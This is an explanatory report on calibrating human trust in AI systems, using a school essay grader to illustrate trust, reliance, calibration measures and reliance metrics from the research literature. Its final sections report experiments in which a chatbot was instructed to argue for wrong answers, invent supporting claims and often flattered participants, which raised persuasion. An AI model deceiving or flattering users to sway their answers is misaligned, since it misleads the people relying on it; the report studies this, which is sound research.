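# Calibrating trust in AI systems: performance, operation and ethics

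## What trust in an AI system means

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system actually delivers. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems can rarely check every output, so they have to judge how far to depend on these systems, and they can trust them too much or too little. Research on this problem began well before today's chatbots. It grew out of work on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, which borrowed much of its vocabulary from studies of trust between people in organisations.

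Suppose a secondary school buys an AI system to grade essays. A teacher uploads her class's essays and the marking scheme, and the system returns a grade and a paragraph of comments for each pupil. She can change any grade before it goes on the record. When she wonders whether to trust the system, she may be asking any of three questions, and a yes to one doesn't answer the others. The first is whether the grades are right, for instance whether an experienced marker would give the same ones. The second is whether the system works dependably in her school, with scanned handwriting, a patchy network and a supplier who changes the software without warning. The third is whether it treats her pupils acceptably, which includes whether it marks down children who learned English late and what the supplier does with the pupils' essays.

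### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation*, a review of automation research by Lee and See (2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Most research on people and AI uses this definition, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). The question of trust arises only when a person depends on the agent. A teacher who marks every essay herself, and looks at the system's grades afterwards out of curiosity, is not trusting it with anything. Some people also stand to be harmed more than others. A wrong grade may lead to an awkward conversation for the teacher but keep the pupil out of a higher set, and the pupil usually has no say in whether the school uses the system.

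Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a grade, following a suggestion or handing over the whole job. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that can lead to reliance. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In the school, scanning thirty handwritten essays may take longer than reading them.

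Reliance without trust is just as easy to find. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. People may also cooperate because they have no alternative, like a teacher who has 120 essays due on Monday or whose head teacher insists on the new system. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object to studies that measure programmers' trust by how often they accept AI-written code, because use does not establish trust. Many programmers use these tools despite distrusting their accuracy. Similarly, a log showing that teachers keep nearly every grade is weak evidence that they trust the AI grader, since they may simply be tired.

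An AI system's actual trustworthiness consists of the properties that warrant trust in it, whether or not anyone perceives them. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish this from perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's impression of those properties. They point out that engineers can build a safe and accurate system but cannot program anyone's trust in it, because people form impressions from limited cues. The essay grader's comments are one such cue. A fluent, tactful paragraph about a pupil's argument may persuade the teacher that the grade beside it is sound, although writing smooth feedback and judging an argument are different skills.

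Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each occur without the other two. An AI grader may be trustworthy, agreeing closely with experienced markers, while a teacher who has read about chatbots inventing facts distrusts it and marks by hand. A second teacher may trust a poor grader but not use it because the exam board requires human marking. A third may rely on a poor grader, passing on its marks because the head teacher told him to, even though he doubts every one.

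### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust is more trust than a system's record warrants, and undertrust is less. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate undertrust with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the potential benefit.

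Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capabilities. This can be confusing because many theorists, as Scharowski and colleagues explain, regard distrust as more than a lack of trust. They see it as an active suspicion that moves people to protect themselves. Such suspicion is warranted when a system is bad. If a teacher suspects that an AI grader marks at random, and it does, she has judged it correctly, so "undertrust" would be the wrong name for her attitude.

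Trust can also reach the right level by luck. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers call trust well-grounded when it fits the merits of the person or thing trusted, and justified when it rests on good evidence. A teacher who trusts an excellent AI grader because she likes how its website looks has well-grounded trust without justification. If she trusts a poor grader because of a test report that the supplier forged, her trust is justified but not well-grounded. Calibrated trust corresponds to the well-grounded kind, so a teacher whose trust matches a system's quality does not necessarily have good reasons for it.

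The literature has separate words for behaviour. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. A teacher at the school would be misusing the system if they released a class set of grades without reading them, when the supplier had tested the system only on typed essays and the class's essays were scans of handwriting.

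Parasuraman and Riley observe that disuse commonly follows from false alarms. Suppose the grader also flags essays that stray from the set topic. Two essays in a hundred stray, and the system flags both, but it also flags 5 per cent of the other 98. Its false positive rate, the share of on-topic essays that it wrongly flags, is therefore 5 per cent. Its error rate, the share of all essays that it gets wrong, is also about 5 per cent, which seems low. Yet about five of the seven flags the teacher sees are false. After a few weeks she ignores all flags, including the correct ones.

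Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who work with the result. A head teacher who cuts marking time to ten minutes a class because "the system does it now" makes misuse likely, regardless of what the teachers think of the grades.

Two more terms name tendencies in people:

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence. The teacher reads an essay, thinks it deserves a B, sees that the system gave it a D, and enters the D.
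- **Algorithm aversion** is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. She dismisses the system's C, then agrees to a C when a colleague proposes it for the same essay.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026), a paper on teaching machine learning in schools, equates automation bias with excessive trust and algorithm aversion with insufficient trust. This pairing is convenient, but it again conflates attitude with behaviour. The teacher who entered the D may not have had much faith in the system, and may have followed it because she did not want to explain to the head why she had overruled it.

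A well-judged overall level of trust is also not enough for her to know which grades to change. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. This requires discrimination, the ability to tell in each case whether the system's answer is correct. Researchers measure discrimination separately from calibration.

### Performance, operational and ethical trust

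The teacher's questions correspond to three objects of trust. Performance trust is trust that the system's outputs are accurate for the task. Operational trust is trust that the system, and the people who run it, work dependably in the place of use. It covers consistency, updates, security, monitoring and the correction of errors. Ethical trust is trust that the system's purposes and its treatment of people are acceptable, which takes in fairness, privacy, honesty and accountability. (Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine at all, as opposed to relying on it.)

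Performance, operation and ethics are considered separately because they require different evidence. To judge performance, a school that uses an AI system to grade essays can compare the system's grades with those of experienced markers on essays like its own pupils'. A confidence score, the system's own estimate of the chance that a given answer is correct, may help with single essays if that estimate is reliable. Neither would reveal that the supplier replaced the underlying model in March, or that nobody at the school knows how to correct a grade once it has gone home. To judge operation, the school needs records of changes and faults, and someone responsible for reading them. A system could perform well and be well run and still raise ethical problems, for example if the supplier used children's essays to develop other products without asking their parents.

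Operational trust covers the people and rules around the software as well as the software itself. Similarly, Lee and See note that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Manzini and others, cited by Baltes and colleagues, extend this idea to AI assistants, arguing that users need evidence about the assistant's design, the practices of the company that develops it, and oversight by outside bodies.

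### Other ways to divide trust

This is a practical division, not an established model. Researchers have divided trust in several other ways, usually to explain where it comes from.

Mayer and colleagues named ability, benevolence and integrity as the grounds for trust between two people at work. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, as their example of a mentor shows. A mentor may know the company well and be scrupulously honest, but have no attachment to the junior employee who is deciding whether to confess a mistake. A kind mentor who lacks ability may tell the wrong people about the mistake and damage the employee's career. Ability applies fairly well to software, but Haritz and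 colleagues remark that benevolence and integrity do not apply easily to something that is not an agent.

Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines. Their bases of trust are performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent). Everett and colleagues prefer two dimensions, performance trust and moral trust. Moral trust covers whether people see a system as ethical and sincere, and it does not require the machine to have real morals or intentions. They take the distinction from a questionnaire that the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed to study trust in robots. Malle and Ullman (2023) call it a measure of trust in the title of *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, but describe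 it as a measure of perceived trustworthiness. It captures what people believe about the robot, which comes before trust in Lee and See's chain.

These schemes correspond on plain accuracy but differ on other complaints a teacher might raise. The table applies each scheme's own terms to the essay grader, which none of these researchers had in mind.

| Division | The grades are often wrong | The same essay gets a B on Monday and a C on Thursday | The supplier shares pupils' essays |
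|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, operational, ethical | Performance | Operational | Ethical |
| Mayer and colleagues: ability, benevolence, integrity | Ability | Integrity | Integrity |
| Lee and See: performance, process, purpose | Performance | Process, or performance | Process |
| Everett and colleagues: performance, moral | Performance | Performance | Moral |

Consistency is the hardest quality to classify. Mayer and colleagues treat consistency in someone's past actions as a sign of integrity. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), a catalogue entry for Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, lists "consistent" with "reliable" and "predictable" among the items for performance trust. Lee and See put consistency under process, reliability under performance, and predictability under both in different parts of their review. Mayer and colleagues assign reliability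 in the management researcher Mishra's model of trust to integrity, while Lee and See assign it to performance. These differences arise partly because some of the work is about trust in people and some is about trust in machines. Erratic behaviour raises doubts about a colleague's principles, but in a machine it mostly suggests poor construction.

Purpose is also narrower than it sounds. If the supplier built the grader to give feedback on practice drafts and the school uses it for final grades, the system fails on what Lee and See call purpose, even though nobody meant any harm. In this report's terms, that is an operational fault, and perhaps also a performance fault, since the system may not have been tested on final essays. The reverse case is more worrying. Everett and colleagues point to a questionnaire whose "purpose" items mostly concern whether the developers designed the machine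 for a specific task. A system designed and used for the same bad end could score well on them.

Some faults fit two categories under any classification scheme. If the grader's comments praise a sentence that the pupil never wrote, the teacher can treat this as an error, which is a matter of performance. She can also feel that the system has lied to her, and Everett and colleagues expect sincerity to matter more as chatbots gain a reputation for stating falsehoods. A single bad comment may therefore lower her trust on both counts, even if every grade in the set was right.

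## How to tell whether trust matches reliability

To find out whether its teachers trust the essay grader too much, a school has to compare their trust with the system's performance. Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A teacher's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a grader that gets 95 per cent of essays right barely more than one that gets 60 per cent right. Specificity is how far her trust varies with the part of the system and with changes over time. It is high if she trusts the grades but not the comments, or if her trust falls after a bad software update and recovers once the supplier fixes the fault.

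### Believed accuracy and actual accuracy

The simplest measure of calibration puts trust and performance in the same unit. The school asks each teacher how many of 100 grades she expects to be right, averages the answers, and subtracts the number that are right:

calibration gap = mean believed accuracy − actual accuracy

If the teachers guess, on average, that the system will get 90 of 100 grades right and it gets 80, the gap is +10 points, which is overtrust. An average guess of 70 would give −10, which is undertrust. The measured accuracy is also only an estimate. If experienced markers check 100 grades and find 80 right, the system's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent, so the school has no grounds to tell a teacher who guessed 85 that she trusts the system too much.

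The gap can also be zero because errors cancel out. If one teacher expects 95 right grades and another expects 65, their average matches the actual 80, but each is 15 points off. The same can happen with a single teacher. Suppose 60 of the 100 essays are typed and the system grades 57 of them correctly, while the other 40 are scans of handwriting and it grades 23 correctly. A teacher who expects 80 per cent on both kinds is right overall, but her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. She undertrusts the system on typed essays, where it gets 95 per cent right, and overtrusts it by more than 22 points on handwriting.

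A correct belief about the average also doesn't tell the teacher which grades to change. Knowing that 80 of the 100 are right, she might accept 80 and re-mark 20. If she picks the 80 at random, about 16 of them will be wrong, and about 16 of the 20 she re-marks were already right. A colleague with the same belief might accept exactly the 80 right grades. Both teachers accept the same number, but only the colleague can discriminate between right and wrong grades.

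Many experiments on calibration do not fully test whether trust matches reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 studies in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. Most commonly, researchers compared trust ratings for a more reliable and a less reliable system, and took higher ratings for the more reliable one as a sign of calibration. That result shows that people can rank the two systems, but they may still overtrust both. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability, but a correlation doesn't show whether people overreact to changes in reliability.

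Eighteen of the papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images, and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for both speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images it was best to delegate, given how reliable the aid was. Delegating 18 might count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. Wischnewski and colleagues caution that people may also delegate to save themselves work.

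### Counting good and bad changes of mind

To measure discrimination, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked participants to decide, showed them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. They set aside every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, because agreement gives no clue to whose judgement the person relied on. The remaining cases yield two ratios:

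relative AI reliance = times a person who was wrong switched to correct advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice correct

relative self-reliance = times a person who was right resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

Someone who could always tell when the system was right and when it was wrong would score 100 per cent on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt anyone will manage this in practice, partly because some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn.

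Now suppose the system marks the same 100 essays as pass or fail, again getting 80 right. The teacher first marks them all herself. She and the system are both right on 50 and both wrong on 10. On 30 essays only the system is right, and she switches to its verdict in 24 of them. On the last 10 only she is right, and she keeps her own verdict in 4. Her relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. If she doesn't change the verdicts they agree on, she gets 50 + 24 + 4 = 78 essays right. Alone, she would have got 60 right and the system 80.

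The advice helped the teacher a great deal, but the AI alone would have given the school two more correct verdicts. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This is a stricter test than following good advice more often than bad. To pass it with the same 24 good switches, the teacher would have to keep her own verdict on 7 of the 10 essays where only she is right.

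Neither ratio means much without the other. Schemmer and colleagues had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among the 100 participants who received plain advice, relative AI reliance was about 30 per cent and relative self-reliance about 72 per cent. This means they switched to the AI's answer about 30 per cent of the time when it was right and about 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the self-reliance figure as evidence that participants could recognise wrong advice fairly well, but people who seldom change their minds will resist wrong advice whether or not they recognise it. The teacher is better at telling right advice from wrong, switching 80 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong.

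The ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed important features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

A combined score for appropriate reliance can improve even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. When a system is usually right, almost anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance, and there was no evidence that they had become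 better at telling good advice from bad.

### Three ways to classify the same decisions

Researchers don't agree on which decisions to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of appropriate reliance:

- The traditional view, in ten studies, compares the advice with the final decision. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.
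- The appropriateness view, also in ten, uses Schemmer and colleagues' ratios.
- The dominance view, in two, comes from Cabitza and colleagues and concerns how far a technology sways people, for better or worse.

The table applies their labels to the teacher's 100 verdicts.

| Teacher at first | System | Teacher finally | Essays | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
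| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
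| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

(The teacher could also abandon a verdict that she and the system shared, but she never does so here.)

On the traditional view, she over-relies on the system 16 times. On the appropriateness view, she does so only 6 times, because she would have got the other 10 essays wrong anyway. On the traditional view, she also gets credit for following correct advice on 74 essays out of 80, although she had already reached the same verdict on 50 of them. With only two possible verdicts, "appropriate reliance" in the traditional sense means the same as a correct final answer.

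The appropriateness view is therefore more useful to a school that wants to know how the system affects its teachers' judgement. It also takes more time, because teachers have to mark essays before they see the system's grades, which is the work the school bought the system to avoid. Marking a sample this way would be enough. The results might still make normal practice look better than it is, since a teacher who has already committed to a grade may think harder about changing it than one who sees the system's grade first.

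All these labels work best when advice is simply right or wrong. If the teacher gives an essay a B, the system gives it a D and she settles on a C, it isn't clear whether she relied on the system. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree, though they treat it as all or nothing to simplify the discussion. Raees and Papangelis add that text from generative AI often has no fixed right answer to compare it with, and the grader's written comments are text of this kind.

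### What the person could have known

A deeper objection to judging people by how their decisions turn out is that a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose the teacher has good evidence that the system is right in nine out of ten disagreements over typed essays. She follows it on one such essay, and it is wrong. By Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, she has relied on the AI incorrectly, but she made the best choice open to her and should do the same next time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by the result, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the choice was sensible given what the person knew at the time.

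*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of grading strategies into a measure. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right given that information, and always goes with the one more likely to be right. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. They over-rely on it if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-rely if it is lower. The teacher went with the system in 30 of 40 disagreements (24 good switches and 6 bad ones), so her reliance level is 75 per cent.

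Whether 75 per cent is too high depends on how well a reader can tell from an essay whether the teacher or the system is right. If a careful reader could always tell, the ideal decision-maker would follow the system only in the 30 disagreements where it is right, and would finish with 90 correct verdicts. The teacher's level of reliance would then be ideal, and all 12 of the verdicts she loses would come from misjudging which essays to follow the system on.

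If the essays give no clue about who is right, the teacher would do best to follow the system every time, because it is right in three out of four disagreements. She would then get 80 verdicts correct. By this standard she under-relies on the system, even though her relative self-reliance of 40 per cent makes her look too easily swayed. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet researchers using the usual definition often attribute most of the loss to people accepting the AI's mistakes.

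The best score a teacher can expect will usually lie in between. Suppose 28 of the disagreements concern typed essays, where the system is right 25 times, and 12 concern handwritten ones, where the teacher is right 7 times. A teacher who knew this would follow the system on typed essays and her own judgment on handwritten ones, and would get 50 + 25 + 7 = 82 verdicts right. If whether an essay is typed is the only useful clue, no teacher could expect to do better than 82, and it would be unfair to hold her to 90.

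Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the ideal into two parts:

- reliance loss = ideal score − best possible score at the person's own reliance level
- discrimination loss = best possible score at the person's own reliance level − actual score

Dividing each loss by the most that the person and the AI could gain from working together makes it possible to compare experiments. Measuring the losses separately matters because each calls for a different remedy. People who follow a system too often may need to hear how accurate it is, whereas people who follow it on the wrong cases need help with individual answers.

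Guo and colleagues tried this on data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have done little good.

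In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. Changing the display therefore could not have made people working with the AI perform much better than the AI alone. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal reliance level, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

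The method's weak point is that the ideal decision-maker's score is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as essays are. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues let this imaginary person learn from the very answers in the data, which sets the standard too high. Their conclusions held when they checked them by sorting similar cases into groups. A school could do something similar with groups it can easily count, such as typed and handwritten essays.

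### When a check is worth the time

Counts of right and wrong decisions don't include the time checking takes. A teacher with 100 grades to approve can't reread every essay in full, so she needs a rule for dividing her time among them.

Let *p* be the error rate for essays of a given kind, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of a check. If she lets a grade through unchecked, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If she checks it, she pays *c* and nothing more, assuming that the check always finds the error and that correcting it takes no extra time. She should therefore check when

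*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ *L*

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and an undetected error leads to 60 minutes of meetings, emails and re-marking. Checking then saves time on average if the error rate is above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8 per cent. The system's overall error rate is 20 per cent, so a teacher who knew only this figure should check all 100 essays, which would take 500 minutes. If she also knew that the error rate was 5 per cent on typed essays and 42.5 per cent on handwritten ones, she should check only the 40 handwritten essays. That would take 200 minutes, and dealing with the three errors left among the typed essays would take another 180, so she would spend two hours less in total.

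She will pass on those three wrong grades without having read the essays. That counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, but it is also sensible given these trade-offs.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that checking finds the error. If she catches only half the errors, each check is worth half as much, and the threshold doubles to about 17 per cent. Poor checks therefore justify fewer checks, but if checking is that unreliable, the school should find a better way to check or reconsider using the system, rather than take comfort from the time saved. Teachers who see the system's grade before they reread an essay may well miss errors because of automation bias.

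The answer also depends on whose losses are counted, and the 60 minutes cover only the teacher's. If the school judged that a wrong grade harms a pupil as much as ten lost hours, the threshold would fall below 1 per cent and she should check every essay.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

All these measures require someone to count errors or record decisions. Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier, and Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire is a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Seven of the statements are favourable to the system and five are unfavourable.

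Questionnaire scores can't be compared directly with accuracy. If teachers give an AI grader an average trust score of 5 out of 7 and it is right 80 per cent of the time, we can't tell whether they trust it too much or too little, because there is no established score for 80 per cent accuracy. The questionnaires also mix competence with morality. Everett and colleagues note that the same scale includes "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". A teacher who thinks the system grades well but its supplier is dishonest may get a middling score that reflects neither opinion.

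Scharowski and colleagues tested whether the 12 statements measure a single thing. In an online experiment, 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. The answers fitted acceptably only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate factors, rather than as opposite ends of the single scale Jian and colleagues had proposed.

This affects how researchers should score the answers. Many reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and average all 12. On a scale from 1 to 7, a teacher who agrees strongly with everything and gives every statement a 6 would then score 4.3, close to the 4 of a teacher who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout. Separate scores for trust and distrust would show how different the two teachers' attitudes are. The result is a good reason not to average trust and distrust, though it doesn't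 quite prove that they are different attitudes, since favourable and unfavourable statements often form separate factors in questionnaires on other subjects too.

Self-reported reliance is also only a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.425). Reported reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

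People also act on advice from systems they say they don't trust much. In a cross-cultural study described by Everett and colleagues, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several other studies in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations. Better-informed beliefs about a system don't necessarily change behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped them judge the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

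It is sometimes reasonable to follow a system one calls untrustworthy. A teacher who thinks the system is right 65 per cent of the time may well call it untrustworthy. She should still follow it if she thinks she would be right only 60 per cent of the time and can't tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. A questionnaire also usually covers the system in general, whereas her decision concerns one essay, with its own difficulties and deadline.

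Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ratings can still help explain behaviour that is unclear from records alone, such as a teacher keeping every grade an AI suggests.

Large opinion surveys are even further from measuring calibration. Everett and colleagues report a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted AI for healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Differences between countries may partly reflect different habits in answering surveys. The survey can't show whether "almost half" is too many or too few, because "AI overall" has no error rate to compare with people's trust. To test calibration, a survey would have to ask about a particular system and task, such as an AI grader marking handwritten essays by 14-year-olds,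 and someone would have to mark the same essays to check the grader's accuracy.

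## Why trust in an AI's answers departs from their accuracy

A teacher may approve a thousand grades from an AI essay grader by the end of term without finding out how many were right, because nobody gives her the correct grades afterwards. She hears from pupils who think they deserved more, but rarely from those who got more than they deserved. Otherwise, she judges the system by how its comments read and how often she agrees with its grades. Her trust can end up well above or well below the system's accuracy, and little in her normal work will correct it.

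### Missing feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people can learn how reliable an AI assistant is by talking to it. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, one at a time, and answered again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how many people switched to its answer.

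In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was one they were unsure about. Of those whose chatbot had been right every time, 95 per cent switched to its answer. The figure was 80 per cent after a half-right record and 61 per cent after four errors out of four. The students had learned something, but most still followed an assistant that they had just watched fail four times. (About 40 per cent would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their first answers.)

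The second experiment, with 128 students, left out the feedback, and the differences disappeared. An always-wrong chatbot persuaded 89 per cent and an always-right one 90 per cent.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to groups with and without feedback. This time, students had already answered the last question correctly, with 95 per cent confidence on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations and got feedback, 67 per cent gave in to a chatbot with a perfect record and 21 per cent to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

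The table shows the share of participants whose final answer to the last question matched the adviser's. It includes the fourth experiment, which compared AI advisers with human ones.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Participant's first answer to the last question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
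| 2, AI | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | Sure, and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | Sure, and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Feedback brought people's reliance closer to the chatbot's record but didn't protect them from its next mistake. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer after four correct ones, it persuaded 67 per cent of the students who had received feedback to give up a right answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who hadn't. In Fok and Weld's terms, giving in was arguably a reasonable strategy despite the bad outcome, because the feedback had shown these students that the chatbot was right all four times and that two of their own confident answers were wrong.

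Students without feedback did resist some falsehoods. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was true and 48 per cent if it was false. Yet by the last question they followed the always-wrong chatbot about as readily as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep a particular answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. A teacher could likewise correct one odd grade after another without concluding that the essay grader was unreliable.

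### High trust at the start

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a chatbot from the first conversation, and that this reliance fell mainly when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the chatbot once it had proved reliable.

The participants in the fourth experiment were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, and all the decision-makers got feedback. Their adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. Across all five conversations, they ended up with the adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65 per cent when it was a person. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the figures were 83 and 50 per cent.

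These figures don't show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI. The researchers told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor". Nearly everyone advised by the AI recognised it, but about half of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made little difference to whether they switched. The AI probably argued better. Its messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, often on a subject they knew little about. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations.

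A good record can add to people's trust in AI, so the claim that they only lose trust also needs qualifying. Most of the answers that advisers defended in those first conversations were true, which made them easier to accept. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations with an equal mix of true and false answers, reliance on the AI rose from 74 per cent at the first conversation to 90 per cent after a perfect record. However, a starting level of 74 per cent doesn't leave much room for an increase.

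The samples and questions limit how widely these percentages apply. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, about 21 years old on average, so nobody has tested the no-feedback result on the older adults in the fourth. The researchers also chose questions that people found hard. In a trial run, students got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Someone who can't answer a question has good reason to defer, but an English teacher who knows a lot about essays has less. Participants earned nothing for being right, and everything took place in one sitting. The chatbot had also been told to argue for false answers, and an ordinary chatbot that makes an honest mistake may defend it less hard. The experiments show how far people can rely on a chatbot when they can't check its answers, but they don't measure how often chatbots mislead people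 in daily life.

### Persuasion and flattery

A conversation with an AI persuades people more than a bare answer does. In the third experiment, some students saw only a line naming the AI's recommended answer. On the last question, 17 per cent of them switched, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation, although the AI was wrong every time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that explanations alone can also increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

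Flattery may add to this. Jones and colleagues coded the tactics in their transcripts and found that flattery was the one most consistently associated with success. When the chatbot flattered a participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high. This is a correlation, and the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed agreeable. Flattery also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 flattered people in 8 per cent of conversations, against 40 per cent for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still persuaded most of them.

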